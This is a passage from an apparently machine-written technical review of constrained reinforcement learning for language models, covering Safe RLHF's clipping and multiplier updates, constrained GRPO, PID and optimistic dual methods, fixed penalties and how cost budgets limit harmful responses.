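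The simplest correction is to combine the advantages before clipping, as some software libraries for constrained reinforcement learning do. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* computes (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage)/(1 + λ), and OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives the same expression for PPO-Lagrangian. Another correction keeps the terms separate but takes the larger product for the cost. The two corrections give identical gradients in the lock-picking case, but they differ when the reward and cost terms push in opposite directions. With a reward advantage of +3, a cost advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, combining first gives a slope of 0, because the combined advantage is positive and the ratio is already above the allowed range. Separate clipping with the larger cost product gives a slope of −0.5, which pushes the ratio back towards that range.

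For responses that the cost model scores as unsafe, Peng and colleagues print the same pair of terms as Dai and colleagues, with the smaller product in both terms. Peng and colleagues build on Safe RLHF and follow it in other details, so the repetition is weak evidence that either group chose the form on purpose.

A slip in the equation seems more likely. The same appendix prints the supervised loss as minus the probability of the example answer, without the logarithm that ordinary supervised training uses. The probability of a whole answer is so close to zero that this loss would have almost no gradient. Code does not always match the printed equations, so the fault in the clip is a reason to check an implementation, not evidence that Safe RLHF's published models trained badly.

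The correction's practical effect also depends on how often ratios leave the range from 0.9 to 1.1. On the first step with a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, and the printed and corrected forms have the same gradient. The gradients differ only if training takes further steps on the same responses, and they differ more when those steps are large.

### Replacing the critics with a group of responses

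Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes critics altogether. It comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and has become the most common way of fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning without a critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

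If four responses earn 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, not part of the reward, so it doesn't need to be split.

A constrained version of GRPO needs four networks instead of Safe RLHF's six and trains only one of them. But the model has to generate more responses per prompt, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a refusal turns into advice about weapons, an accurate critic can locate the sentence where that happens, while GRPO can only penalize the whole response.

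Standardising also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1.9, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.1 give the same four advantages as 1, 1, 3 and 3, although the rewards in the first set barely differ. With a single reward, this mostly changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. With a reward and a cost, the update also depends on whether training combines them before or after standardising.

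### Mixing before or after standardising

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with learned multipliers and compares the two orders of mixing and standardising. The reward has weight λ_R and the cost has weight λ_C. These add up to one, as the weights in Safe RLHF do after the division by 1 + λ. Mixing first forms a single score for each response, S = λ_R R − λ_C C, and then standardises the score. Standardising first computes separate advantages for reward and cost, then mixes them. Both orders produce one combined advantage before the clip, so neither has the fault in Safe RLHF's printed formula.

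Write σ_R, σ_C and σ_S for the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the mixed score within a group. Girgis and colleagues prove that mixing first is the same as standardising each component and then weighting it by

λ_R × σ_R / σ_S for the reward, and λ_C × σ_C / σ_S for the cost

Suppose reward and cost are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and each has a weight of 0.5. The mixed score then has a standard deviation of about 1.03, and the effective weights are 0.97 for reward and 0.24 for cost, a ratio of four to one even though the original weights were equal.

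Their sensitivity theorem describes what happens when training changes a weight. For a fixed group, let g be the update from mixing first, and let N_C be the direction that makes the costlier responses more likely. The derivative of g with respect to the cost weight is

−N_C / σ_S + g × Cov(S, C) / σ_S²

The first part is the intended effect, a stronger push away from costly responses. The second arises because the weight also changes σ_S, by which the whole update is divided. Girgis and colleagues call this coupling, since a change in one multiplier alters the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. (The weights also compete because they add up to one, but that happens in both orders.)

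The second part in the theorem is a multiple of g, so within one group it changes the update's length but not its direction. Mixing first therefore keeps the Lagrangian's relative weighting of reward and cost for each prompt. But it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, which alters the direction of the update across a whole batch.

The problem is clearest when all responses in a group earn the same reward. The mixed score then varies only through λ_C × C, and dividing by its spread cancels λ_C, so a multiplier of 0.01 penalizes cost as strongly as one of 0.9. Lowering the multiplier during training therefore doesn't relax the constraint on such prompts. Similarly, when all responses have the same cost, even a tiny remaining weight on reward acts at full strength.

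Standardising first avoids this because it keeps the cost part of the advantage proportional to λ_C. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that others had already recommended that order for GRPO with several fixed-weight rewards. Their own argument is about constraints, which work only if raising the multiplier reliably strengthens enforcement.

### What standardising first distorts

Girgis and colleagues also acknowledge that standardising first does not preserve the original Lagrangian. In the example with spreads of 2 and 0.5, standardising gives reward and cost equal influence, but one point of cost now offsets four points of reward instead of one. A constant factor would do no harm, since training would settle on a smaller multiplier. But the spreads differ between prompts and change as the model learns, so a single multiplier produces many different trade-offs between reward and cost.

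The penalty for a violation rises as violations become rarer, even if the multiplier stays the same. Suppose the cost is 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 for one that does not, with eight responses per group. If four break the rule, the spread of the cost is 0.5, and their advantage is 2λ_C lower than it would be if they complied. If only one does, the spread is 0.33 and the penalty is about 3λ_C. In a group of 64 with a single violation, the penalty is about 8λ_C.

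At a violation rate of 1%, spread evenly over prompts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, so they have no differences in cost to learn from. The few groups that do contain one receive the amplified penalty, so enforcement relies on a few strong, noisy corrections.

For yes-or-no costs and groups of eight, the distortion is modest, since the penalty varies only between 2 and 3 times λ_C. A learned cost model would make it much worse. Three responses with costs of −5.1, −5.0 and −4.9 are all clearly safe, but standardising gives them the same advantages as costs of −5, 0 and 5. Training would then push the model away from the least cautious of three harmless answers as strongly as from a dangerous one, which could encourage over-refusal on prompts where the responses are already safe. Using only the cost model's safe/unsafe classification would avoid this problem but lose the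 finer information in its rankings.

### Results in a gridworld, in driving and in mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first tested both orders in a simulated world of 100 squares. An agent has to reach a goal without letting its battery fall below 10% or stepping on lava, which covers a fifth of the squares. They set a 1% limit on the rate of each kind of violation and trained for 512,000 episodes with five random seeds. When they mixed first, both violation rates soon dropped to nearly zero and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. When they standardised first, the rates rose towards the 1% limit, the agent performed better at its task, and the runs varied less.

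Staying far below a limit shows that the multiplier was no longer controlling the cost, though it is not a safety failure. A second test, which used fixed weights, confirms this. When the reward and cost were mixed before standardising, a lava weight of 0.01 already cut lava visits almost to their minimum, whereas standardising first made visits fall gradually as the weight increased. The small weight probably had such a large effect because the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. In many groups, every attempt therefore earns the same reward, and even a tiny penalty dominates the update.

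The driving test used a three-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text and plans a car's path. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The overall score also counts progress and comfort. In the table, the collision and drivable-area rates come from the real scenes.

| Method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision | On drivable area |
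|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, mixing first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% |

Standardising before mixing did better than mixing before standardising on both overall scores. With mixing first, the drivable-area constraint had nearly all the weight during training and still missed its target, while the car's progress continued to increase. This is the opposite of the gridworld result, but the same mechanism could explain it. When all sampled paths stay on the road, or all leave it, the small weight on progress determines the update.

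No method reached 99% on either constraint in the table, although the test scenes were deliberately difficult. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses learned critics, came closest on collisions and had the best score on the synthetic scenes, which start the car from disturbed positions. The results therefore support standardising first within GRPO more than they support dropping the critics.

The mathematics test gave school word problems to models of three sizes. The main reward was for short answers, with correctness, proper formatting and giving a whole number as constraints. The comparison includes GDPO, an earlier method that standardises each reward separately but has no learned multipliers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

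| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, mixing first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

The harm from a weakly enforced constraint is clearest in the largest model. With mixing first, its answers averaged 120 tokens and 73.1% were correct. With standardising first, they averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. PPO-Lagrangian had slightly more correct answers still, with an average of 328 tokens. Its poor result at three billion parameters, where answers averaged 753 tokens and only 76% had the right format, looks more like a failed run than a general weakness of critics.

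All the costs in these experiments are rules that a program can check, such as whether the agent touched lava or the answer was right. A learned cost model's errors could interact with standardising in ways that these tests cannot detect. According to Girgis and colleagues, *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) does apply GRPO to text safety. It scores responses for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and adds the four scores with equal fixed weights, so high scores on the others can make up for a low safety score.

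## How the weight on harm changes during training

Safe RLHF raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is above the budget b and lowers it once the cost is below. To do this, Dai and colleagues use the rule

ln λ' = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − b)

where λ' is the new multiplier and α is a step size. Write v for the excess, the average cost minus the budget. The rule then multiplies λ by exp(αλv), which keeps it positive whatever the cost.

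The extra λ on the right appears because the gradient step is taken on ln λ. The penalty term in the Lagrangian is λv, whose slope is v with respect to λ but, by the chain rule, λv with respect to ln λ. The multiplier therefore moves faster when it is larger.

### Runaway growth and slow decay

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rule in constrained reinforcement learning, which adds αv to λ and replaces any negative result with zero. The table compares the two rules for a starting λ of 1, a step size of 0.04, and an average cost that stays five points over or under the budget.

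| Updates | Safe RLHF, over budget | Safe RLHF, under budget | Additive, over budget | Additive, under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6.26 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,751 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0 |

Treating the number of updates t as continuous explains the pattern. Safe RLHF's rule becomes dλ/dt = αvλ², which means that 1/λ falls at the constant rate αv. Starting from λ0, the solution is

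λ(t) = λ0 / (1 − αvλ0t)

In the example, αvλ0 is 0.2, so the denominator reaches zero at t = 5 and λ becomes infinite. The real rule changes λ in steps and lags slightly behind the formula, so λ is only 6.26 after five updates and explodes two updates later. With a shortfall of 5, the formula becomes 1/(1 + 0.2t), and λ takes 45 updates to fall to 0.1 and 495 to fall to 0.01.

A large λ can also fall quickly. When harm is five points under budget, λ falls from 6.26 to below 1 in three updates, and from 21.9 to 0.27 in one. Near zero, λ rises and falls slowly. If λ is 0.1 when the model goes five points over budget, it needs more than 45 updates to return to 1. A long safe stretch can therefore leave training slow to react to new harm. Under the additive rule, λ can drop all the way to zero, but it climbs back to 1 in five updates.

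Runaway growth in λ does less damage than the figures in the table suggest, because dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates from growing with it. Cost gets 86% of the weight at λ = 6.26 and 96% at λ = 21.9. At λ = 1,751, the reward gets less than a thousandth of the weight, so the model has almost no incentive to be helpful.

In a working run, the excess should shrink as the greater weight on cost brings the cost down. The formula implies that the model has roughly 1/(αvλ0) updates to get close to its budget.

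### The settings in each round

Dai and colleagues changed the budget, the starting multiplier and the step size between rounds. The last column shows the result of the deadline formula for an excess of 5.

| Round | Budget b | Starting λ | Step size α | Updates until runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 5 |

The later rounds used a stricter budget and a multiplier that changed faster. A model that ended the first round with an average cost of 0 would start the second 3 over budget, if the newly trained cost model scored it the same way. At those settings, it would have about 17 updates to reduce the excess.

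The published plot of λ and average cost covers the first round, which had the smallest step size. Dai and colleagues report that λ falls once the model meets the constraint, and that this avoids over-optimising for harmlessness. They give a similar explanation for the third round, when the model was already safe enough and training mostly preserved its harmlessness. The first-round plot cannot confirm that explanation, because the third round used a different budget and four times the step size.

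### Averages, delays and caps

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a moving average of recent scores because a single batch is too noisy. If the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 16 responses has a standard error of 1.25, and the average of 128 has a standard error of 0.44. The longer average reduces random changes in λ, but it includes responses from earlier versions of the model, so λ keeps rising for a while after the current model has met its budget.

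A copy of a training script by PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group's software project, includes other safeguards. It averages cost over a window of 128 and caps λ at 5. It can also hold λ at its starting value for a number of steps, which would give the cost average and the cost critic time to settle, but this delay is set to zero. The copy is on Hugging Face, and its commented-out lines suggest that somebody edited it, so its values may not be the group's own defaults.

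The cap matters in this script because the step size is 0.1, ten times the value in the first published round. With an excess of 5 and a starting λ of 1, three uncapped updates would raise λ to 1.65, 3.76 and then 24.6, so λ would hit the cap at the third update. At the cap of λ = 5, the reward still has one sixth of the weight.

A cap also limits what the constraint can enforce. If meeting the budget requires a multiplier of 8, a run capped at 5 will stay over budget however long it lasts, and will in effect train on the fixed combination r − 5c. A developer should therefore check whether λ stayed at its cap toward the end of the run. Peng and colleagues use a penalty weight that, unlike λ, never decreases.

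### Why the multiplier overshoots

Even without runaway growth, λ tends to overshoot. It rises as long as the model is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the budget, and it keeps pushing the cost down from there. λ then falls, but it stays too high for some time, and by the time it is low enough, the cost may be rising quickly again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the step size, since λ allows violations if it reacts too slowly and makes the policy overly conservative if it reacts too strongly.

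Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the problem in terms of control engineering. The additive rule is an integral controller, since λ is proportional to the sum of all past excesses. They add a proportional term, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing:

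λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

with negative results again set to zero. Suppose the accumulated excess is 40 and K_I is 0.05, so the integral term is 2. If the current excess drops from 5 to 0, an integral controller leaves λ at 2. With a K_P of 0.2 as well, λ drops from 3 to 2 at the moment the model meets its budget. The derivative term works earlier still, raising λ while cost is climbing and before it has gone over the limit.

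These terms require tuning three settings instead of one. According to the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), too large a K_P makes the multiplier oscillate, too large a K_D makes it react to noise, and too large a K_I makes it respond too much to old errors. Stooke and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. Without a step like this, the effect of λ = 1 depends on the scale of the cost scores, because doubling every score changes the policy update in the same way as doubling λ.

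*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the integral term grows especially fast when the budget is tight and the starting model is unsafe. Safety fine-tuning usually starts this way. The paper replaces the sum of past excesses with a weighted average, which cannot grow without limit. But old excesses drop out of the average, so both the average and λ are zero once the excess has been zero for long enough. A model that needs a positive λ to stay safe will therefore settle somewhat above its budget.

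### The optimistic primal-dual method

Control theory is one way to describe the oscillation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) instead describes it as a failure of a two-player optimisation, in which the policy (the primal variable) is updated to raise the Lagrangian and λ (the dual variable) is updated to lower it.

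The simplest example has two numbers, x and y. Each update adds s × y to x and subtracts s × x from y, where s is the step size. The solution is x = y = 0, but each update moves the pair around that point and slightly away from it, multiplying the distance by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 updates. The average of the positions still approaches the solution. This helps little with a language model, since a developer releases the last model from a run, not an average of the models along the way.

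The KL penalty dampens this circling, but perhaps not enough. Li and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and two possible responses. The frank response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. With a cost budget of 0, the model can give the frank response at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the same as the reference model's. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both policy and multiplier, ordinary updates spiral away from this solution, while the optimistic method converges to it.

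The outcome depends on that large step size. Near the solution, if both ordinary updates use the previous step's values, each step multiplies the squared distance to it by roughly 1 − 0.05s + 0.21s², where s is the step size, 0.05 is β, and 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7. At s = 0.6 the factor is 1.046, so errors grow. When s is below about 0.24, the factor is less than 1 and the ordinary method also converges, though slowly. Optimism therefore allows larger steps in this example, but convergence doesn't require it.

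The optimistic method first makes a trial update of the policy and the multiplier, then uses the trial values in the real update. In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues use a simpler version for λ. Where the ordinary rule would use the current gradient g, theirs uses

2 × (current g) − (previous g)

If g falls from 5 to 3, the rule uses 1 in its place. If g falls from 5 to 2, the rule uses −1, so λ starts to fall while the model is still over budget. The rule is closely related to Stooke and colleagues' controller. The value it uses equals the current gradient plus its latest change, and the changes sum to the current gradient. The logarithm of λ therefore follows a sum of past gradients plus the current one, which is an integral term and a proportional term with equal coefficients.

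The convergence theorem covers the full method with exact updates over all possible policies. It assumes that:

- some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition);
- all reward and cost scores are bounded;
- the reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

Under these conditions the policy and λ approach the solution at a geometric rate, so a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor with each iteration. For a policy with parameters, such as a neural network, Li and colleagues also assume that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the log-probabilities, and that each computed update is close to the exact one. The policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the best solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the update errors and on the minimum probability of a response. This minimum is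 tiny for whole texts, so the corollary is unlikely to give a useful error bound for a real language model. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

Their experiment trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They chose large steps, 0.5 for the multiplier and a policy learning rate about five times that of Safe RLHF, to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, whereas ordinary training was less safe. When the same reward and cost models evaluated the finished policies, the optimistic version also scored better on both reward and cost.

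This experiment is a fair test of robustness to large steps, but it does not compare the optimistic method with well-tuned ordinary training. It also does not follow the theorem closely, because the policy side uses standard PPO without a trial update, and the multiplier step is far larger than the one Li and colleagues suggest in the theorem. Their suggested step would be about 0.03 for a single constraint with scores of up to 10.

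### No update rule wins consistently

The most extensive comparison of multiplier rules comes from simulated robots. Spoor and colleagues used eight tasks, four in which a robot navigates around hazards and four in which it runs under a speed limit. To see what was achievable, they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit with the additive rule and with a proportional-integral controller. The study took 2,480 training runs in total.

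The methods were compared 16 times, with two cost limits per task. The best method in each comparison was the one with the best result among those whose average cost met the limit. The additive rule was best in seven comparisons, the controller in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit in the remaining one. The additive rule's average cost exceeded the limit in four comparisons, compared with seven for each of the other methods.

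Changing the cost limit could reverse the ranking within a single task. On a task where a robot had to push a box, the additive rule met a limit of 10 and the controller narrowly missed it, while the reverse happened at a limit of 25. Averages also hid large differences between seeds. On one running task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have been far over the limit.

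Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration of the controller, with no derivative term, so their results do not rule out an advantage for a carefully tuned one. Their policies were also small networks, and the costs came from a simulator. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that any one rule will suit every budget. It also supports repeating a constrained run with several seeds, though this takes a lot of compute for a language model.

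Earlier theory, which Spoor and colleagues summarise, guarantees convergence when the policy learns on a faster timescale than the multiplier λ. The policy can then adapt to each value of λ before λ moves much further. Safe RLHF's update rule makes this hard to maintain because λ changes faster when it is larger, so a step size that is small enough at λ = 1 may be too large at λ = 10. Methods that fix λ before training the policy avoid this problem.

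### Larger models and more constraints

Dai, Li, Pandit and their colleagues all ran their language-model experiments on models of about seven billion parameters with a single constraint. Girgis and colleagues used up to three constraints, on models of at most seven billion parameters. Results at this scale may not carry over to larger models. The update rule uses only λ and the average cost, so it does not depend on model size. But if a larger model's behaviour changes faster or slower during training, the same step size could produce a different pattern of overshoot.

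More constraints probably call for smaller steps. In Li and colleagues' theorem, the suggested step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of constraints, so the step for nine constraints is one third the size of the step for one. This step size is sufficient for the proof, but it is not a measured requirement. One constraint can also take weight from the others, as the drivable-area constraint did in Girgis and colleagues' driving test.

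### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

Pandit and colleagues remove the changing multiplier altogether. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

E[r] − λ × max(E[c] − b, 0)

plus the usual KL penalty, with λ fixed at 20. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within budget and grows with any excess above it.

The toy case from the background section, with its frank and cautious answers and a budget of 0, shows the appeal of this penalty. If the model is frank a fraction p of the time, its average reward is 1 + 2p and its average cost is 3p − 1. Up to p = 1/3 there is no penalty, so more frankness is better. Beyond that, reward rises by 2 per unit of p and the penalty rises by 3λ. For any λ above 2/3, the best choice is p = 1/3, which solves the constrained problem, so a weight of 20 works as well as a weight of 1. But with the ordinary fixed combination r − λc, a weight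 of 20 would make the model cautious all the time.

This property, called exactness, means that a developer need only choose a large enough λ. Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result. If rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget and exceeds the budget by at most ε.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the constrained solution's reward is non-negative. Suppose a safe answer has a reward of −10 and a cost of 0, an unsafe answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 0. With R = 10 and λ = 15, the theorem limits the excess cost to 0.67. But the unsafe answer scores 10 − 15 = −5 and the safe one scores −10, so the best policy always gives the unsafe answer and its excess cost is 1. Requiring λ to be at least 2R/ε repairs the proof.

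Even the repaired guarantee is too loose for the experiments. The settings clip scores at 50. If nothing else bounds the reward, λ = 20 limits the excess cost to 5, but the cost can only range from 0 to 1. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy, not the one PPO finds, and it limits only the average cost. Pandit and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for ensuring safety only on average, but acknowledge that their own penalty doesn't ensure that each response is safe either.

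### The switch in practice

Pandit and colleagues turn the penalty on or off depending on the average cost of the current batch. When it is on, cost has 20 times the weight of reward, and they do not divide by 1 + λ. They say this design avoids the oscillation of a changing multiplier. But when the average is close to the budget, training may alternate between ignoring cost and almost ignoring reward. Their batches hold only four prompts per device, with one response each, so chance alone could often turn the penalty on or off.

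The printed equations leave some doubt about how the experiments were run. One equation has the wrong sign and would raise the cost whenever the model was over budget, although another gives the correct direction. If the listed budgets of −0.4 and −0.5 are meant literally, the penalty would always be on, because costs cannot be negative, and the method would reduce to the fixed combination r − 20c. The minus signs may just be a convention, since Safe RLHF also writes its budget with one. In that case, a budget of 0.5 would allow half of all responses to have the maximum cost.

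The results of an experiment with different weights also conflict with exactness. When Pandit and colleagues fixed λ at 30, their cost model scored every response as safe, but many responses became much less helpful. A penalty that acts only above the budget should not cause this loss, since any sufficiently large λ has the same solution. Noisy batches or a penalty that never switched off could explain the loss. When λ varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, were scored as safe. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right λ depends on the task, so the method still needs tuning.

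### The new cost model and the results

Certifiable Safe RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels. The classifier is built on the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained for safety, and training updates only the top six layers and a new output layer. It outputs a probability of harm. The full dataset has about 3,680 examples, of which a human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280. The rest include model-written examples, prompts in the style of a jailbreak benchmark and a selection from Safe RLHF's data. The classifier's reported accuracy of 98% was measured on just 48 examples.

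To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of cost model and objective. People then judged the policies' responses to the team's own prompts and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of jailbreak resistance.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
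| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order on JailbreakBench. Changing the cost model alone improved safety more than changing the objective alone. Making both changes improved safety by more than the sum of their separate effects.

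The improvement from the fixed penalty may come more from its size than its form. The penalty applies a weight of 20 as soon as a batch exceeds the budget, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier starts at 0.5 or 1 and has to grow. That growth would be especially slow with the new classifier, because the classifier's costs cannot exceed 1. With a starting λ of 1 and a step size of 0.04, the runaway time is 50 updates for an excess of 0.5, compared with 5 for an excess of 5. Unless Pandit and colleagues raised the step size to match the new scale, the changing multiplier was at a disadvantage when combined with the new classifier. A fairer test would also include a multiplier that starts at 20.

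Safe RLHF's cost model, which two of the policies used, also misjudged Safe RLHF's own test data. When Pandit and colleagues ran it on 1,000 of those examples, it again marked nearly everything as unsafe, all 534 unsafe responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones. This suggests a misplaced threshold. If the same fault affected training, the average cost would have looked far too high, and both objectives would have discouraged harmless answers.

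People compared the new method's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new method's response in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. The margin for helpfulness was narrower, at 602 to 503 with 67 ties. The prompts came from the team's own test set, which resembles the data used to train the new classifier.

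## Setting the cost budget and what it permits

A developer has to choose the cost budget that the multiplier enforces. Dai and colleagues set theirs to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, and list it among the training settings. They describe the budget as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. It does so only loosely, because it limits the average cost-model score, and very different rates of harm can give the same average.

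### The units of the budget

A response with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance of being more harmful than a borderline response, but a budget of −3 doesn't limit unsafe responses to 5%, because it constrains only the average cost. If every response has a cost of −3, none is unsafe. If 80% of responses have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 5, the average is still −3, but one in five is unsafe.

A budget b on the average cost can limit the share of unsafe responses, those with a positive cost, only if costs have a minimum. If no response can cost less than −C, the unsafe share is at most 1 + b/C. It approaches this bound when every safe response costs −C and every unsafe one costs just above zero. With a budget of −3, the bound is 50% for a minimum cost of −6 and 75% for a minimum of −12. With a budget of 0, the bound is 100%, so the budget doesn't limit the unsafe share.

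Cost models also differ in the scale of their scores. Doubling every score would keep all the rankings and signs the same but turn an average of −3 into −6. The cost models in Safe RLHF probably did differ in scale, because Dai and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared score to the cost model's loss in the second and third rounds, but not in the first. This penalty pulls scores towards zero, so a budget of −3 is harder to meet with the later cost models than with similar models trained without it.

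A budget's strictness also depends on the mix of prompts, because harmless prompts tend to pull down the average cost. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix at the start of every round, combining prompts unrelated to safety, risky prompts that the model already handled, risky prompts that it did not, and new attacks from red-teaming.

### Limits from measured quality

A developer can also choose a limit by measuring where a score stops being useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this for rewards instead of costs in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They measured the value at which over-optimisation begins, which they call the proxy point, and trained the model to reach it but not exceed it.

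Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and old model even then, to write the next line in everyday conversations, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the real next line, and the intent score records whether a classifier gives both lines the same purpose, such as informing or asking. They measured "real quality" with a different formula, which averages three measures of overlap with the real line and three measures of variety, such as vocabulary size.

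They first trained with PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted quality against the reward. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value of one depends on the other, so they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both and took its highest point. This gave limits of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which worked better than limits set at the two separate peaks.

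The most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the model as close as possible to the reference model while requiring both rewards to equal their limits. Its multipliers range from −1 to 1, so when a reward exceeds its limit, the multiplier can turn negative and push the reward back down. Safe RLHF's multiplier is never negative, so it cannot push the cost back up when the cost falls below its limit.

ξ-PPO ended with higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, although Moskovitz and colleagues had chosen the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the limits. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. The position of the limits mattered. With limits 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off lower. With limits 10% higher, training pushed the rewards past their useful range and quality suffered.

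Finding limits this way takes many runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the limits within a single run of twice the usual length, using Nelder-Mead, a search method that needs only the measured quality at each setting. This gave good results too, but they caution that the range of reachable limits was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

They chose the quality formula so that both rewards would eventually stop tracking quality, not to represent human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that well-placed limits help when scores are known to fail, but it gives little evidence of how often learned scores fail in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same procedure to a learned reward model and uses a second "gold" model to measure quality.

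To do the same for a cost model, a developer would have people label responses at several points in training, then look for the average cost below which harm stops falling or helpfulness starts to drop. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true measure of quality. For safety, this means collecting new human labels for each new cost model and mix of prompts.

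### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

A short derivation shows which responses a budget lets through. For one prompt and a fixed λ, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − λc(y)] − β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible responses. The budget adds only a constant, λb, which does not affect the choice. The solution is

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( (r(y) − λc(y)) / β ) / Z

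where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r − λc = β log(π_λ / π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove this result for the constrained problem in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) build their training method on it in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. The result describes a model that can assign any probabilities, and PPO can only approximate such a model.

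Chittepu and colleagues also show that the slope of the best policy's average cost with respect to λ is minus the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost. One can therefore find the λ that a budget requires by bisection, checking at each step whether the average cost is too high or too low.

### A worked case with three answers

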